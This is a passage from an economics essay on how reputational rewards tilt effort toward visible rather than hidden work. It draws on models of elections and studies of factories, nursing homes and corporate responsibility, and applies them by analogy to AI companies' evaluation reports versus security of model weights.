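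Reputation has value in the model because it helps the government win elections. The government faces an election with probability D, which Mani and Mukand use as their measure of democracy. Voters compare the government's estimated ability with an average challenger's, but they are also swayed by charisma, a random quantity that can lie anywhere between −c₀ and c₀. Each unit of reputation raises the government's chance of winning by 1/(2c₀). If staying in office is worth R, a unit of reputation is worth RD/(2c₀). This value is called the stakes, S.

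The government adds resources to each good until the marginal cost equals the reputational reward:

S·ha/(hτ + ha + hb) = Ca and S·hb/(hτ + ha + hb) = Cb

Ca and Cb are the marginal costs of the two goods. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the stakes and leaves:

ha/hb = Ca/Cb

The government therefore divides its resources according to how precisely voters can judge each good, regardless of how much they value it. A planner maximizing voters' welfare would instead set Ca/Cb equal to λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the weight of good A in that welfare. Mani and Mukand point out that the government would still put more into good A than into good B even if voters got no benefit from A.

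Voters care about both goods, but by election day this term's goods have already been provided. In the model, the next government will face no further election and will make no effort, so what it provides will depend only on its ability. It is therefore rational for voters to treat this term's outcomes only as evidence about ability, and to rely more on the outcome that is more precise. A customer choosing an AI supplier may be in a similar position. She might care most about whether the company can keep her data and its model weights safe, but still judge it mainly by its evaluation reports because those are the best evidence she has.

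Companies know more about their own safety work than outsiders do, whereas the model assumes that the government knows no more about its ability than voters do. Mani and Mukand argue that this difference need not matter. When ability and resources add together, able and less able governments gain the same amount from an extra unit of resources. They therefore make the same choices, so voters can't infer ability from those choices.

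The assumption that one ability lies behind both goods matters more. If voters thought that preventing famine and preventing malnutrition took unrelated skills, success at one would not change their view of the other. Mani and Mukand allow ability to matter more for the less visible good, B, by replacing τ with kτ in its outcome, where k is greater than 1. Their result still holds if the difference in noise is large enough. The reward for B becomes proportional to k·hb, so at the precisions above, ability would have to matter four times as much for B before the two goods earned equal credit. Security work might meet that condition if a break-in revealed much more about a company's general competence than a weak evaluation report did.

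### Outcomes with many causes

An outcome can be fairly easy to measure and still have low visibility. Literacy, for example, depends on parents, teachers and local communities as well as on the government, so when it rises or falls, voters can't tell how much credit or blame the government deserves.

Mani and Mukand represent this by adding n outside causes to the outcome. The precision of the outcome is one divided by the sum of the variance of its ordinary noise and n times the variance of each cause. Suppose two goods both have ordinary noise with a variance of 1, but the second also has four outside causes, each with a variance of 0.75. The second good's total variance is 4 and its precision is 0.25, so the government gets a quarter as much credit for it as for the first. Publishing the figures more accurately would help very little, since most of the uncertainty is about what caused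 them.

A year without a theft of an AI company's weights has low visibility for the same reason.

Different audiences may also see different things. In an extension, Mani and Mukand split voters into two groups, each of which wants a different good and can observe only that good. If the smaller group sees its good clearly enough, the government may favour that good over the one most voters want. A small audience that reads technical reports closely could influence an AI company in a similar way.

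### Higher stakes

In Mani and Mukand's model, more democracy raises the stakes. They prove that total effort then rises, and that the gap between the two goods widens if the goods are substitutes in cost and marginal costs don't rise too steeply. They say there are three possibilities for the individual goods but describe only two. In one, the more visible good grows while the less visible one stays the same. In the other, both grow, but the less visible one grows by less. They never discuss a fall in the less visible good, which would be displacement.

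An example with numbers shows when it happens. Let A be visible work and B hidden work at an AI company, with the precisions already used (hτ = 1, ha = 1 and hb = 0.25) and stakes of 9. The reputational rewards are then 4 for a unit of visible work and 1 for a unit of hidden work. Let the cost of effort be:

C = ½ea² + ½eb² + γea·eb

As in the teacher example, γ measures how much each kind of work raises the marginal cost of the other. The company's two conditions are 4 = ea + γeb and 1 = eb + γea.

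If γ is zero, the company does 4 units of visible work and 1 of hidden work. Doubling the stakes would double both, to 8 and 2. The gap would widen from 3 to 6, even though hidden work would grow. If γ is 0.25, the company does 4 units of visible work and no hidden work, because the visible work raises the marginal cost of the first unit of hidden work to 1, which is all it earns.

Reputation hasn't displaced any safety work at the second company, even though the company looks bad. If the reputational stakes were zero, it would do no safety work of either kind, just as the teacher who disliked all work did none on a fixed wage.

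So the example needs intrinsic motivation, which is added by subtracting 3(ea + eb) from the cost, as in the teacher example. The company might have engineers who want to secure the weights, or managers who worry about what a thief would do with them. The next table compares stakes of 0 and 4.5, and each pair lists visible work first.

| | Efforts at stakes 0 | Efforts at stakes 4.5 | Hidden share |
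|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 3.5 | 50% to 41% |
| γ = 0.25 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.4 and 2.4 | 50% to 35% |
| γ = 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 4.33 and 1.33 | 50% to 24% |

Reputation tilts effort toward visible work in all three rows. Hidden work grows in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls by a third in the last, so only the last row shows displacement.

Solving the two conditions for hidden work gives the general rule:

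eb = [3(1 − γ) + S(hb − γha)/(hτ + ha + hb)] / (1 − γ²)

The stakes, S, multiply hb − γha. If this is negative, higher stakes reduce hidden work. So with these costs, displacement requires:

γ > hb/ha

This rule comes from combining Mani and Mukand's conditions with quadratic costs and is not a theorem in their paper. It compares two effects of higher stakes, which raise the reward for hidden work in proportion to hb but also raise its marginal cost, because the company does more visible work. The second effect is larger when the two kinds of work compete strongly, or when outsiders can judge visible work far more precisely than hidden work.

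If outsiders can't judge hidden work, hb is zero, and any competition between the tasks is enough to draw effort away from the hidden one. The teacher whose bonus depended on a test of basic skills was in this position. When outsiders can see a little of the hidden work, reputation draws less effort away from it than that bonus would, because the hidden work also earns a small reward.

As with the teacher, displacement is not necessarily harmful. In the last row of the table, the company gives up two-thirds of a unit of hidden work and adds two and a third units of visible work. The public loses only if a unit of hidden work is worth more than three and a half times as much as a unit of visible work.

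### Better measurement of visible work

In a test-score scheme, a more accurate test doesn't change the bonus rate for other tasks. But when the reward is reputation, giving more weight to one result means giving less to the others. Suppose outsiders become much better at judging evaluation reports, and ha rises from 1 to 4. With stakes of 9, no intrinsic motivation and γ at zero, visible work rises from 4 units to about 6.9, while hidden work falls from 1 unit to about 0.4.

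Neither kind of work makes the other harder to do here. Hidden work falls because outsiders who have a precise measure of the company's ability give less weight to a vague one. The company still does some hidden work, whereas it would do none if nobody cared about its reputation. Besides reducing hidden work, the more precise measure lowers the displacement threshold, hb/ha, from 0.25 to about 0.06. *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions* (Nikolova, 2004) similarly finds in a two-task model that more precise information can distort effort and leave the principal worse off.

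### Expectations that confirm themselves

So far, ability and effort have been added together. Mani and Mukand also consider a less visible good for which ability multiplies effort, so a government's talent shows mainly where it commits resources. A gifted education minister with almost no budget may achieve little more than a mediocre one.

Voters' expectations then affect what the government does. If voters expect no effort on schools, they will credit a surprisingly good result to luck or parents, and the government has little reason to try. If they expect serious effort, they will see the same result as a sign of the government's ability, which makes the effort worthwhile. Both outcomes can be stable, and a country can get stuck in the worse one. Mani and Mukand suggest that public awareness campaigns could help by raising expectations.

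This extension also changes the effect of higher stakes. For a country stuck at zero effort on the less visible good, more democracy at first widens the gap, because the government increases its effort only on the visible good. Once the stakes are high enough, zero effort is no longer stable, so the government starts to work on both goods and the gap narrows. Mani and Mukand think this may be why highly democratic countries don't seem to neglect health and education.

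An AI company could be in the same trap. If customers assume that every developer's security is mediocre, a year without a known theft will look like luck, and no developer will gain much by improving. Customers who expected strong security would take the same year as a sign of competence. Expectations can have this effect only if a company's ability shows more where it makes an effort, and if outsiders see at least a noisy result.

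### Visible and invisible counterterrorism

Governments trying to prevent terrorism also face an opponent who adapts. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. Some counterterrorism is observable and works against one tactic, as airport screening does against hijacking. The rest is unobservable and works against terrorism in general, as an informer inside a terrorist group might.

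Bueno de Mesquita finds that electoral pressure makes the government spend more on observable counterterrorism measures than is best for society. The problem is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, because they can switch to one that the government hasn't defended against. Thieves also have many ways to steal an AI model's weights, and a well-publicised defence against one method may mostly lead them to use another.

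The distortion arises only when the government and voters want different things. It is worse if the government cares less than voters do about preventing terrorism, or more about enriching itself. A developer as worried about theft as the public would have less reason to neglect its hidden defences, even if its reputation depended entirely on the visible ones.

Stronger reputational rewards don't always worsen the balance between visible and less visible work. In Mani and Mukand's main model, making office more valuable widens the gap between visible and less visible goods. But Bueno de Mesquita finds that voters can reduce the distortion by making re-election more valuable, for example by demanding less of the government in areas unrelated to security. The effect depends on how the audience decides whom to reward and on what else the agent wants.

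### Can anyone turn the reward down?

Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed that a job with an important unmeasured task should have a low-powered incentive, meaning a reward that varies little or not at all with measured performance. Mani and Mukand say in a footnote that this remedy doesn't carry over to elections. The winner takes everything, so the incentive is inevitably high-powered, and they conclude that the multitask problem is more acute in politics than in contracts.

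Mani and Mukand's own model doesn't quite support this reasoning, because an all-or-nothing prize can come with a weak incentive. The winner takes everything, but before the vote the government has only a chance of winning, which rises gradually with its reputation. A unit of reputation is worth RD/(2c₀), which is small if office isn't worth much or if charisma decides most elections (a large c₀). Mani and Mukand suggest assuming that c₀ is large, to keep the probabilities between zero and one, and this also makes the incentive weaker.

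The premise is even weaker for companies. Each customer may choose a single supplier, but a developer with thousands of customers will gain or lose a few at a time as its reputation changes, so its revenue moves gradually. Several developers can also do well at once. The exceptions are decisions that one buyer or authority makes for everybody, such as when President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. One such decision could matter as much as an election to a developer that depended heavily on that customer.

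The conclusion that the incentive from reputation is hard to reduce holds up better than the argument for it, and it applies whether that incentive is strong or weak. A customer who learns that one AI developer is more careful than another has no reason to ignore this when buying, even if all customers would have been better off had they agreed in advance to ignore it. One large customer or regulator could decide to give less weight to published safety work, but the developer would still be working to impress everyone else.

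Weakening the reputational incentive would also have a downside. In the last row of the table, cutting the stakes from 4.5 to zero would restore the lost hidden work but reduce total safety effort from about 5.7 units to 4.

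## What happened when one dimension was rewarded

In theory, a reward for visible work can make hidden work fall, stay the same or grow. Finding out which happens in practice is hard, because researchers have to measure work that the principal can't see without the agents knowing they are being measured.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got around this by hiring inspectors to work in secret. Their working paper, which became a journal article in 2018, describes an experiment with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs alone, such as packing GPS attachments and wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. The factories recorded how many units each worker made, but they checked no more than 5 percent of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made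 them, so workers risked little by rushing.

The inspectors checked every unit, either in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and traced each defect to the worker responsible. The workers didn't know about the inspectors or the experiment.

A session usually lasted three days. On the first day nothing changed. On the second, half the workers got a letter offering a bonus for each unit they made above an hourly target, and the other half got a letter thanking them for their hard work. The two groups swapped on the third day. In one session the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. In another the bonus averaged 25 yuan per worker, about 40 percent of a day's pay.

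Compared with the first day, output rose by about 9 percent with the thank-you letter and about 26 percent with the bonus. The bonus also led to more mistakes. On average, workers made 1.2 percent of all possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus.

That is an increase of about a third, but the paper's headline figure is 72 percent. The 72 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker's hours with the same worker's other hours. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny amount to every rate. This gives a lot of weight to any change from no mistakes to one or two. They report that their results hold when the added amount is varied. The direction of the effect looks secure, but a third is probably the better estimate of its size.

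Averages for the whole group also hide a large difference between workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage and those who earned a piece rate, a sum for each unit they made. About half of the workers were paid hourly.

| | First day | Letter only | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage: hours in which workers met the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Flat wage: defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
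| Piece rate: hours in which workers met the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
| Piece rate: defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

The last two columns are the most comparable because the same workers spent about the same number of hours under each letter, while the length of the first round varied between sessions. Flat-wage workers produced about 29 percent more with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and their defect rate rose by a third. Piece-rate workers produced about 4 percent more, and their defect rate hardly changed.

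Under the bonus, the flat-wage workers took less care over each unit, but they made many more units, so they may have taken as much care in total. A customer who buys one burglar alarm benefits only from the care that went into that alarm, and by this standard the bonus displaced quality. The factories were not necessarily worse off, because output rose even after subtracting the defects, although a faulty alarm may cost its maker much more than one lost unit.

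The thank-you letter raised the output of flat-wage workers by about 21 percent, and the regression showed no change in their defects. This helps rule out the explanation that people who work faster always make more mistakes. Hong and colleagues think the letter made workers feel that someone was paying attention to them. Unlike the bonus, it gave them no reason to favour quantity over quality.

### Why piece-rate workers kept up their quality

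Hong and colleagues' explanation is that piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit, so they had little room to respond to the bonus. This doesn't follow from every version of the theory. With the costs in the teacher example, a given increase in the reward rate changes effort by the same amount whatever the starting rate. The explanation holds only if the marginal cost of speed rises more and more steeply as a worker speeds up.

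Suppose, ignoring quality for now, that the marginal cost of speed is the square of speed. A bonus of 1 per unit raises the speed of a worker on a flat wage from 0 to 1. A worker who already earns 4 per unit works at a speed of 2, and the same bonus raises that only to about 2.24. Because the second worker speeds up so little, the bonus makes careful work only slightly more tiring.

If this is right, the steady quality of the piece-rate workers' output isn't very reassuring. Their piece rate may have drawn effort away from quality long before the inspectors arrived, in which case the experiment would have started too late to measure the drop.

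However, Hong and colleagues did not choose at random who earned a flat wage. Each factory had its own pay system, and the jobs differed. Flat-wage workers mostly packed or assembled finished products, while all the piece-rate workers handled small parts of clock modules. On the first day, the piece-rate workers' defect rate was about one fourteenth of the flat-wage workers' rate. If the jobs had been the same, the theory would predict the opposite, because a piece rate should already have made workers careless. The most likely reason for the gap is that the clock-module jobs were harder to get wrong. Pay is therefore a plausible explanation for the results, but the difference in jobs could account for some or all of them.

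### Report cards for nursing homes

The factory workers responded to cash. In 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs two large public health insurance programmes, began publishing scores that let families compare nursing homes on a few measures, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. A good score brought no payment, but it could improve a home's reputation and attract more residents.

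In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the quality measures that CMS reported and got worse on those it did not. Demand also became sensitive to changes in the published scores, so homes could gain by improving them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut staff or other inputs to quality, so the more natural reading is that they moved effort from one part of the job to another, rather than simply cutting costs. That shift involves both tilt and displacement. Lu (2023) later described it to a US Senate committee as "teaching to the test".

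Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows more of how this worked by using the staggered release of the report cards. CMS piloted them in six states in April 2002 and extended them to the whole country in November. State inspectors visit nursing homes about once a year, check them on roughly 190 points and issue a citation for each point on which a home falls below the minimum standard. Lu compared homes in the pilot states with homes elsewhere, before and after April, using 5,434 homes inspected between January and September.

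Among the reported measures, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6 percent. The share confined to bed also fell. Three others did not change significantly, and Lu points out that some of them are very hard to improve. For example, good nursing cannot enable a resident who can no longer move to get dressed alone.

In the areas that were not reported, homes in the pilot states received about 1.2 more citations per inspection than they otherwise would have, almost entirely for residents' quality of life and administration. Citations for unreported aspects of medical and nursing care, which are close to what CMS was reporting, hardly changed. Lu suggests that two effects cancelled out, because work on the reported measures took up staff time but also helped with related care, making those tasks partly complements in cost.

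### A national study that found the opposite

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, studied the same report cards across 13,683 facilities and found that both reported and unreported care improved on average. This average shows no displacement, but reported care may still have improved faster, which would be a tilt.

| | Lu's companion paper | Werner, Konetzka and Kruse |
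|---|---|---|
| Homes | 5,434, inspected from January to September 2002 | 13,683 across the country |
| Measure of unreported quality | Inspectors' citations on points outside the report cards | Unreported care of patients recovering after a hospital stay |
| Comparison | Pilot states with other states, before and after April 2002 | Care before and after the report cards |
| Unreported quality | Steady in medical and nursing care, worse in quality of life and administration | Better on average, but flat or worse in low-scoring homes |

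The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, mainly because "unreported quality" means different things in them. Werner and her co-authors studied patient care, the area where Lu's companion paper reported no deterioration. A home that trains its nurses to deal with pain or confinement to bed will probably do better on other medical problems too, but that training does not improve the food, the activities or the paperwork.

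The comparisons also measure slightly different things. If nursing care was improving everywhere during these years, a before-and-after comparison will include that improvement, whatever caused it, and may miss displacement. Lu's comparison between states removes any trend that all states share, so it is better suited to finding displacement, but it covers only the first few months. Homes may have moved staff around at first and made larger improvements later, which a study ending in September 2002 would miss.

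Average care can also improve while inspectors find more violations, if good homes get better and bad homes get worse. Werner and her co-authors found the largest gains in unreported care among homes that scored well or improved a lot on the reported measures, while low-scoring homes stayed the same or got worse.

Lu's result has its own weakness, because citations depend on the inspectors as well as the homes. The report cards might have made inspectors in the pilot states stricter. But stricter inspectors would presumably have issued more citations for medical and nursing care too, and those did not increase. Lu's finding of displacement therefore seems sound for quality of life and administration, at least in the short run. For medical and nursing care, neither study gives much reason to think that report cards did harm on average.

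Lu notes that focusing on the measures CMS picked may have been an efficient use of limited staff, if those measures matter most to residents' health.

### Good behaviour during inspections

The inspections that supplied Lu's data also reward visible work, because they determine whether a home can receive public insurance money and now form the core of the five-star rating that CMS publishes for each home. But inspectors see a home for only a few days a year, so the same work is visible during an inspection and hidden the rest of the time.

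Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records from over 15,000 nursing homes to measure how staffing changed during inspections. On the day with the largest increase, usually the day before an inspection ended, nurses worked 8 percent more hours than normal and nursing assistants worked 3.4 percent more. Total staff hours rose by 5.9 percent. Most of the extra nursing came from the homes' own employees working additional shifts, not from temporary staff.

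Homes also reduced the number of residents they had to look after. New admissions fell by 9 percent on the peak day. The number of residents who left and returned to a nursing home within two weeks rose by 4 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from residents who went back to the same home, mostly after a hospital stay. Having fewer residents raises the number of staff per resident, as hiring would, without improving anything for the residents who had to leave.

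Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. Staff hours were back to normal, or slightly below, the next day. The improvement in vaccinations lasted longer because vaccinated residents stay vaccinated, but it also faded within two weeks as new residents arrived.

Inspectors aren't allowed to announce their visits, and the gap between inspections averages 390 days but varies a good deal. According to press reports that Chen and Dillender quote, homes often know roughly when to expect a visit anyway. The payroll data can't show whether this is true, because CMS requires inspectors to record when an inspection ended but not when it began. A home that added shifts a week before the end may have been preparing for the inspectors or reacting to their arrival.

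This is clear evidence of tilt toward the days that inspectors see, but very weak evidence of displacement. Staff hours dipped only slightly after the inspection, perhaps because people who had worked extra shifts took time off. More importantly, the study can't show whether homes would have provided more or less care on ordinary days without inspections, because every home in it faced them. "Normal" staffing in this study means staffing between one and three months away from an inspection, and the prospect of inspections may well have raised it.

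The ratings also contained real information. Chen and Dillender compared patients who happened to live nearer to a highly rated home with those who lived nearer to a poorly rated one. They estimate that staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average risk. Even though inspectors saw all homes at their best, the better homes still tended to look better. The ratings predicted deaths more strongly among homes whose staffing changed less during inspections.

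Chen and Dillender followed homes that had received one of 14 types of citation. They found lasting improvements after some types, but little effect when the standard was vague and the fines were low. They also found limited evidence of side effects on aspects of care that the citation did not cover.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the voters who give the reward rather than the politicians who respond to it. They compared American election returns with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

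A government that cared only about total costs would keep spending on preparedness until one more dollar prevented only about a dollar of damage. A return of $15 per dollar suggests that spending stopped far too early. The next dollar would probably have prevented less damage than the earlier ones did, but the return could have fallen a long way and still exceeded $1.

This is strong evidence that voters rewarded relief but not preparedness, and fairly good evidence that the government did too little to prepare. It doesn't show that the reward for relief drew effort away from preparedness, which might have been just as low if voters had ignored relief too.

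Votes for relief could reduce preparedness in one way that has no parallel among the factory workers. A government that prepares well will have less damage to repair, and so fewer chances to hand out the relief that wins votes.

Later surveys have found that voters do value preparedness, which points to a different explanation from the short-sightedness implied by "myopic" in the title. A survey can describe a preparedness programme to people before asking what they think of it. But on election day, most voters don't know what their government has spent on flood defences or emergency planning, and they don't notice damage that never happened. In Mani and Mukand's visibility model, a government neglects the less visible good even though voters want it.

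People may also exaggerate in surveys, where they give up nothing by supporting preparedness. The explanation matters because publicity could win votes for preparedness if voters don't know about it, but would do much less if they don't care about damage several years away.

### Where hidden quality fell and where it held

Experiments have given only limited support to Holmstrom and Milgrom's original example, performance pay for teachers. Hong and colleagues cite studies in Kenya and India in which such pay raised results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. They think most earlier tests of the theory found weak effects because the workers knew that someone was watching the unrewarded part of their work. A teacher or craftsman who expects to keep working for the same employer has reason to look after anything the employer can see, whether or not the contract mentions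 it.

Two comparisons support this. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, a quantity bonus did not reduce quality on jobs where managers could observe it. When an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, their reports arrived sooner, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Only their reports to the authors, who didn't know the referees' names, got slightly shorter.

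Hong and colleagues conclude that a principal who can't reward every part of a job should at least try to observe the rest, and perhaps publish what it finds. Judging by the nursing homes, publishing seems to do little to protect unrewarded work if people don't use the information. The "unreported" dimensions in Lu's work were already public as citations before 2002, but families found it hard to compare homes on some 190 separate points. After CMS turned a few of these points into simple scores, quality fell on some of the others.

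Hidden quality also held up where it drew on the same skills as the rewarded work. When homes put effort into reported nursing care, their unreported nursing care benefited too, while administration and quality of life only lost staff time. And hidden quality held up where the reward barely changed behaviour, as with the piece-rate workers, though a larger bonus could easily lower it.

Good motives didn't seem to change how nursing homes responded to the report cards. Lu's companion paper compared for-profit homes with nonprofits, where no owner can pocket the gains from cutting corners. The nonprofits had fewer citations to begin with, but their response was about the same. The teacher example predicts this, because a teacher who enjoys the work more does more of both tasks on a fixed wage but reacts to a bonus in the same way.

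Nonprofits that depended more on donations did worse after the report cards appeared. Each additional percentage point of revenue from donations was associated with 0.39 more citations per inspection, mostly for quality of life and administration. Only about half of the nonprofits reported their donations, so the figure is uncertain. Lu tentatively suggests that small donors rely on the published scores because they can't easily judge a home for themselves, so a home that needs their money has more reason to work on those scores.

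## Corporate responsibility and industrial safety

The nursing homes worked on their published scores to attract residents and donors. Companies have a further reason to do visible good works. Customers, regulators and investors who already think well of a company may treat its next failure as bad luck and punish it less.

### Goodwill as insurance

In *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, Godfrey (2005) argues that the goodwill a company earns from charitable giving can protect its business relationships. He extends the argument to other good works that the law doesn't require. A company's earnings depend partly on the trust of its suppliers, the commitment of its staff and the loyalty of its customers. Ordinary insurers won't cover damage to these relationships, because nobody can put a reliable figure on the loss and companies often cause it deliberately,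 for example by closing a plant.

The mechanism comes from criminal law, where a harmful act usually counts as a crime only if the person who did it had a guilty mind. After an oil spill, outsiders can see the harm but not what the managers knew or intended, so they judge intent by the company's record, much as a court might consider evidence of good character. The record matters most when other evidence is unclear, and least when the company's other behaviour contradicts it. Godfrey doubts that even an excellent record of giving could have saved Enron from harsh punishment.

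If a company's relationships are worth L and it has a probability α of losing them, its expected loss is αL. A risk-neutral company would spend at most that much on good works, even if they gave complete protection. With relationships worth $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing them, the limit is $10 million. Godfrey calls this the optimal amount, although a company that spent all of it would only break even.

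Hidden work can't provide this kind of protection, because outsiders can't credit a company for a record they don't know about. Godfrey advises companies to disclose good works as they happen, since goodwill built after a crisis begins can help only with the next one. A company that first described its years of careful security work the day after a break-in would sound as if it were making excuses.

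The audience also has to approve of the work and believe that the company is sincere. AT&T had long given money to Planned Parenthood but stopped in 1990 under pressure from anti-abortion groups. In Godfrey's reading, the company lost the goodwill of abortion-rights supporters, who now doubted that it had ever been sincere, and gained none from their opponents, who had needed to pressure it into stopping.

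*The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested the insurance idea on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Good works aimed at society at large gave some protection, but those aimed at trading partners gave none, perhaps because helping a customer or supplier looks like ordinary business. If so, an AI company would earn little leniency by stopping rivals from copying its models, because it obviously gains from that.

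### Prevention that nobody sees

The cost of a failure also gives companies a reason to do hidden work. Suppose a failure has a 10 percent chance of happening this year and would cost a company $100 million in lost business and penalties. A repair that cut the chance to 5 percent would save the company $5 million on average, whether or not outsiders heard about the repair. If the repair costs $3 million, even a company that cares only about profit will make it.

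Goodwill can undo this incentive. If the company's good name would halve the punishment, the repair saves only $2.5 million on average and is no longer worth its cost. The company then has less reason to be careful, somewhat like a fully insured driver. This effect, called displacement, can happen even if visible and hidden work never compete for the same staff.

A company has a financial incentive to prevent failures even without goodwill, but that incentive has gaps. The company pays for a failure only if somebody discovers it and traces it to the company. Theft of a model's weights may go unnoticed, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does to other people.

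However, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, found signs that good works protect only companies that also avoid harm. They studied 184 product recalls between 1991 and 2006 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The ratings firm KLD had graded the companies separately on their good works and on harmful behaviour, such as fights with regulators over product safety. Minor and Morgan measured the damage to reputation by the change in share price around each recall announcement, after allowing for other influences.

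| KLD's view of the company | Recalls | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Good works, no record of harm | 19 | +1.10% |
| Neither | 55 | −0.50% |
| Record of harm only | 83 | −0.90% |
| Good works and a record of harm | 27 | −2.51% |

Among companies without a record of harm, those that did good works fared 1.6 percentage points better than those that didn't. Among companies with such a record, those that did good works fared 1.6 points worse. Minor and Morgan think investors saw these good works as a "fig leaf" for bad behaviour. The same figures suggest that avoiding harm was worth 0.4 points to a company with no special good works and 3.6 points to a company that had them. On this evidence, a company that does visible good works has more reason to prevent failures, unlike an insured driver, who has less reason to prevent accidents.

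The evidence is thin, though. Share prices varied so much after recalls that the 1.6-point gap between the two groups with a record of harm has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap could easily be due to chance. The fall in price also includes the direct cost of the recall, as Minor and Morgan acknowledge.

A clean record also doesn't measure hidden work, because KLD could mark a company down only for harm that had come to light. A company that skipped its safety checks and got lucky would look the same as a careful one. Minor and Morgan advise managers to consider which good works they can make known and to whom, because community investments that few people see do little for a company's reputation.

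A summary of later research by the business school HEC Paris reports that any protection from goodwill quickly disappears after further negative events. If so, a company that expects several failures would still have a strong reason to prevent most of them.

### Good works for show

*Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) uses "greenwashing" to describe a company that spends real money on the responsible activities consumers can observe and neglects the ones they can't. This is closer to the multitask problem than false environmental claims, which is what people often mean by the word.

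The model has two types of firm. One cares only about profit, and the other also cares about the social good. Consumers want to buy from the responsible type, but they see only some of what each firm does. When transparency is low, the profit-driven firm greenwashes. Consumers can no longer make an informed choice, but total spending on responsible activities goes up. High enough transparency ends the greenwashing. The responsible firm may then spend extra on visible activities to keep the profit-driven firm from imitating it, and this extra spending shrinks as transparency rises further.

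A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose half the firms are responsible and half are not, and a responsible firm would spend 12 on responsible activities anyway. Consumers will pay a firm 10 extra if they are sure it is responsible, 5 if they think either type is equally likely, and nothing if they are sure it is not responsible.

| Part of the 12 that consumers can see | Responsible firm spends | Profit-driven firm spends | Total |
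|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In the top row, the profit-driven firm spends 4 to copy what consumers can see and earns 5. The responsible firm could prevent this by raising its visible spending to 10, but it would spend 6 more to earn 5 more. In the middle row, copying visible spending of 8 would still be profitable if it earned the full 10, so the responsible firm spends 2 more to remove that profit. In the bottom row, the responsible firm's ordinary visible spending is already high enough to deter copying.

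Total spending on responsible activities is highest when consumers know least. The imitator, which cares only about profit, spends only on visible activities, so the visible share of the two firms' combined spending rises from a third to a half. This tilt doesn't displace other responsible work, because the imitator would otherwise have done none.

Displacement is more likely at the responsible firm, even though it cares about hidden work. If its budget in the middle row were fixed at 12, it would have to cut hidden work from 4 to 2 to cover the 2 it spent on keeping the imitator away. A bigger budget would not necessarily help. Wu and colleagues find that larger budgets can make the social outcome worse, as can giving consumers more bargaining power.

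*Greenwashing Under Competition* (2026) adds rivalry and advertising to a similar model. A profit-driven firm can greenwash with visible activities or with advertisements about its responsibility, and it does so if advertising sways consumers strongly. If advertising sways them moderately, the responsible firm overspends on responsible activities to deter imitation. If advertising sways them only a little, the two types of firm behave differently without this overspending.

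In the model, competition matters most when transparency is low. Greenwashing then persists if competition is weak, while strong competition leads the responsible firm to overspend to prevent it. When transparency is high, more influential advertising can increase both responsible activity and social welfare.

Chen (2023), in *Talk or Walk the Talk?*, models companies that can misreport how green they are. Investors who care more about the environment offer a larger reward for being green, which at first encourages real green investment. Once the reward exceeds the cost of lying, polluting companies start to claim that they are green too. Investors know this and pay less for the claim, so companies that really are green earn less from it. A stronger preference for green companies can therefore reduce green investment. Chen finds that this happens when the cost of misreporting is moderate.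 When the cost is very low, investors can't encourage green investment however much they care.

In AI, the equivalent would be audiences who cared more and more about safety but couldn't check what developers told them.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries.

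BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker, to review safety at its five American refineries. The panel's report (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can cause a fire or explosion. The panel found that a considerable improvement in injury rates had given BP a "false sense of confidence" that its process safety was acceptable.

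A large refinery has enough minor injuries that year-to-year changes in their rate are meaningful. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can go for years without one while its equipment decays, so managers learn very little from a year without an explosion. In the reputation model's terms, the injury rate was a much more precise signal, but of a different kind of safety.

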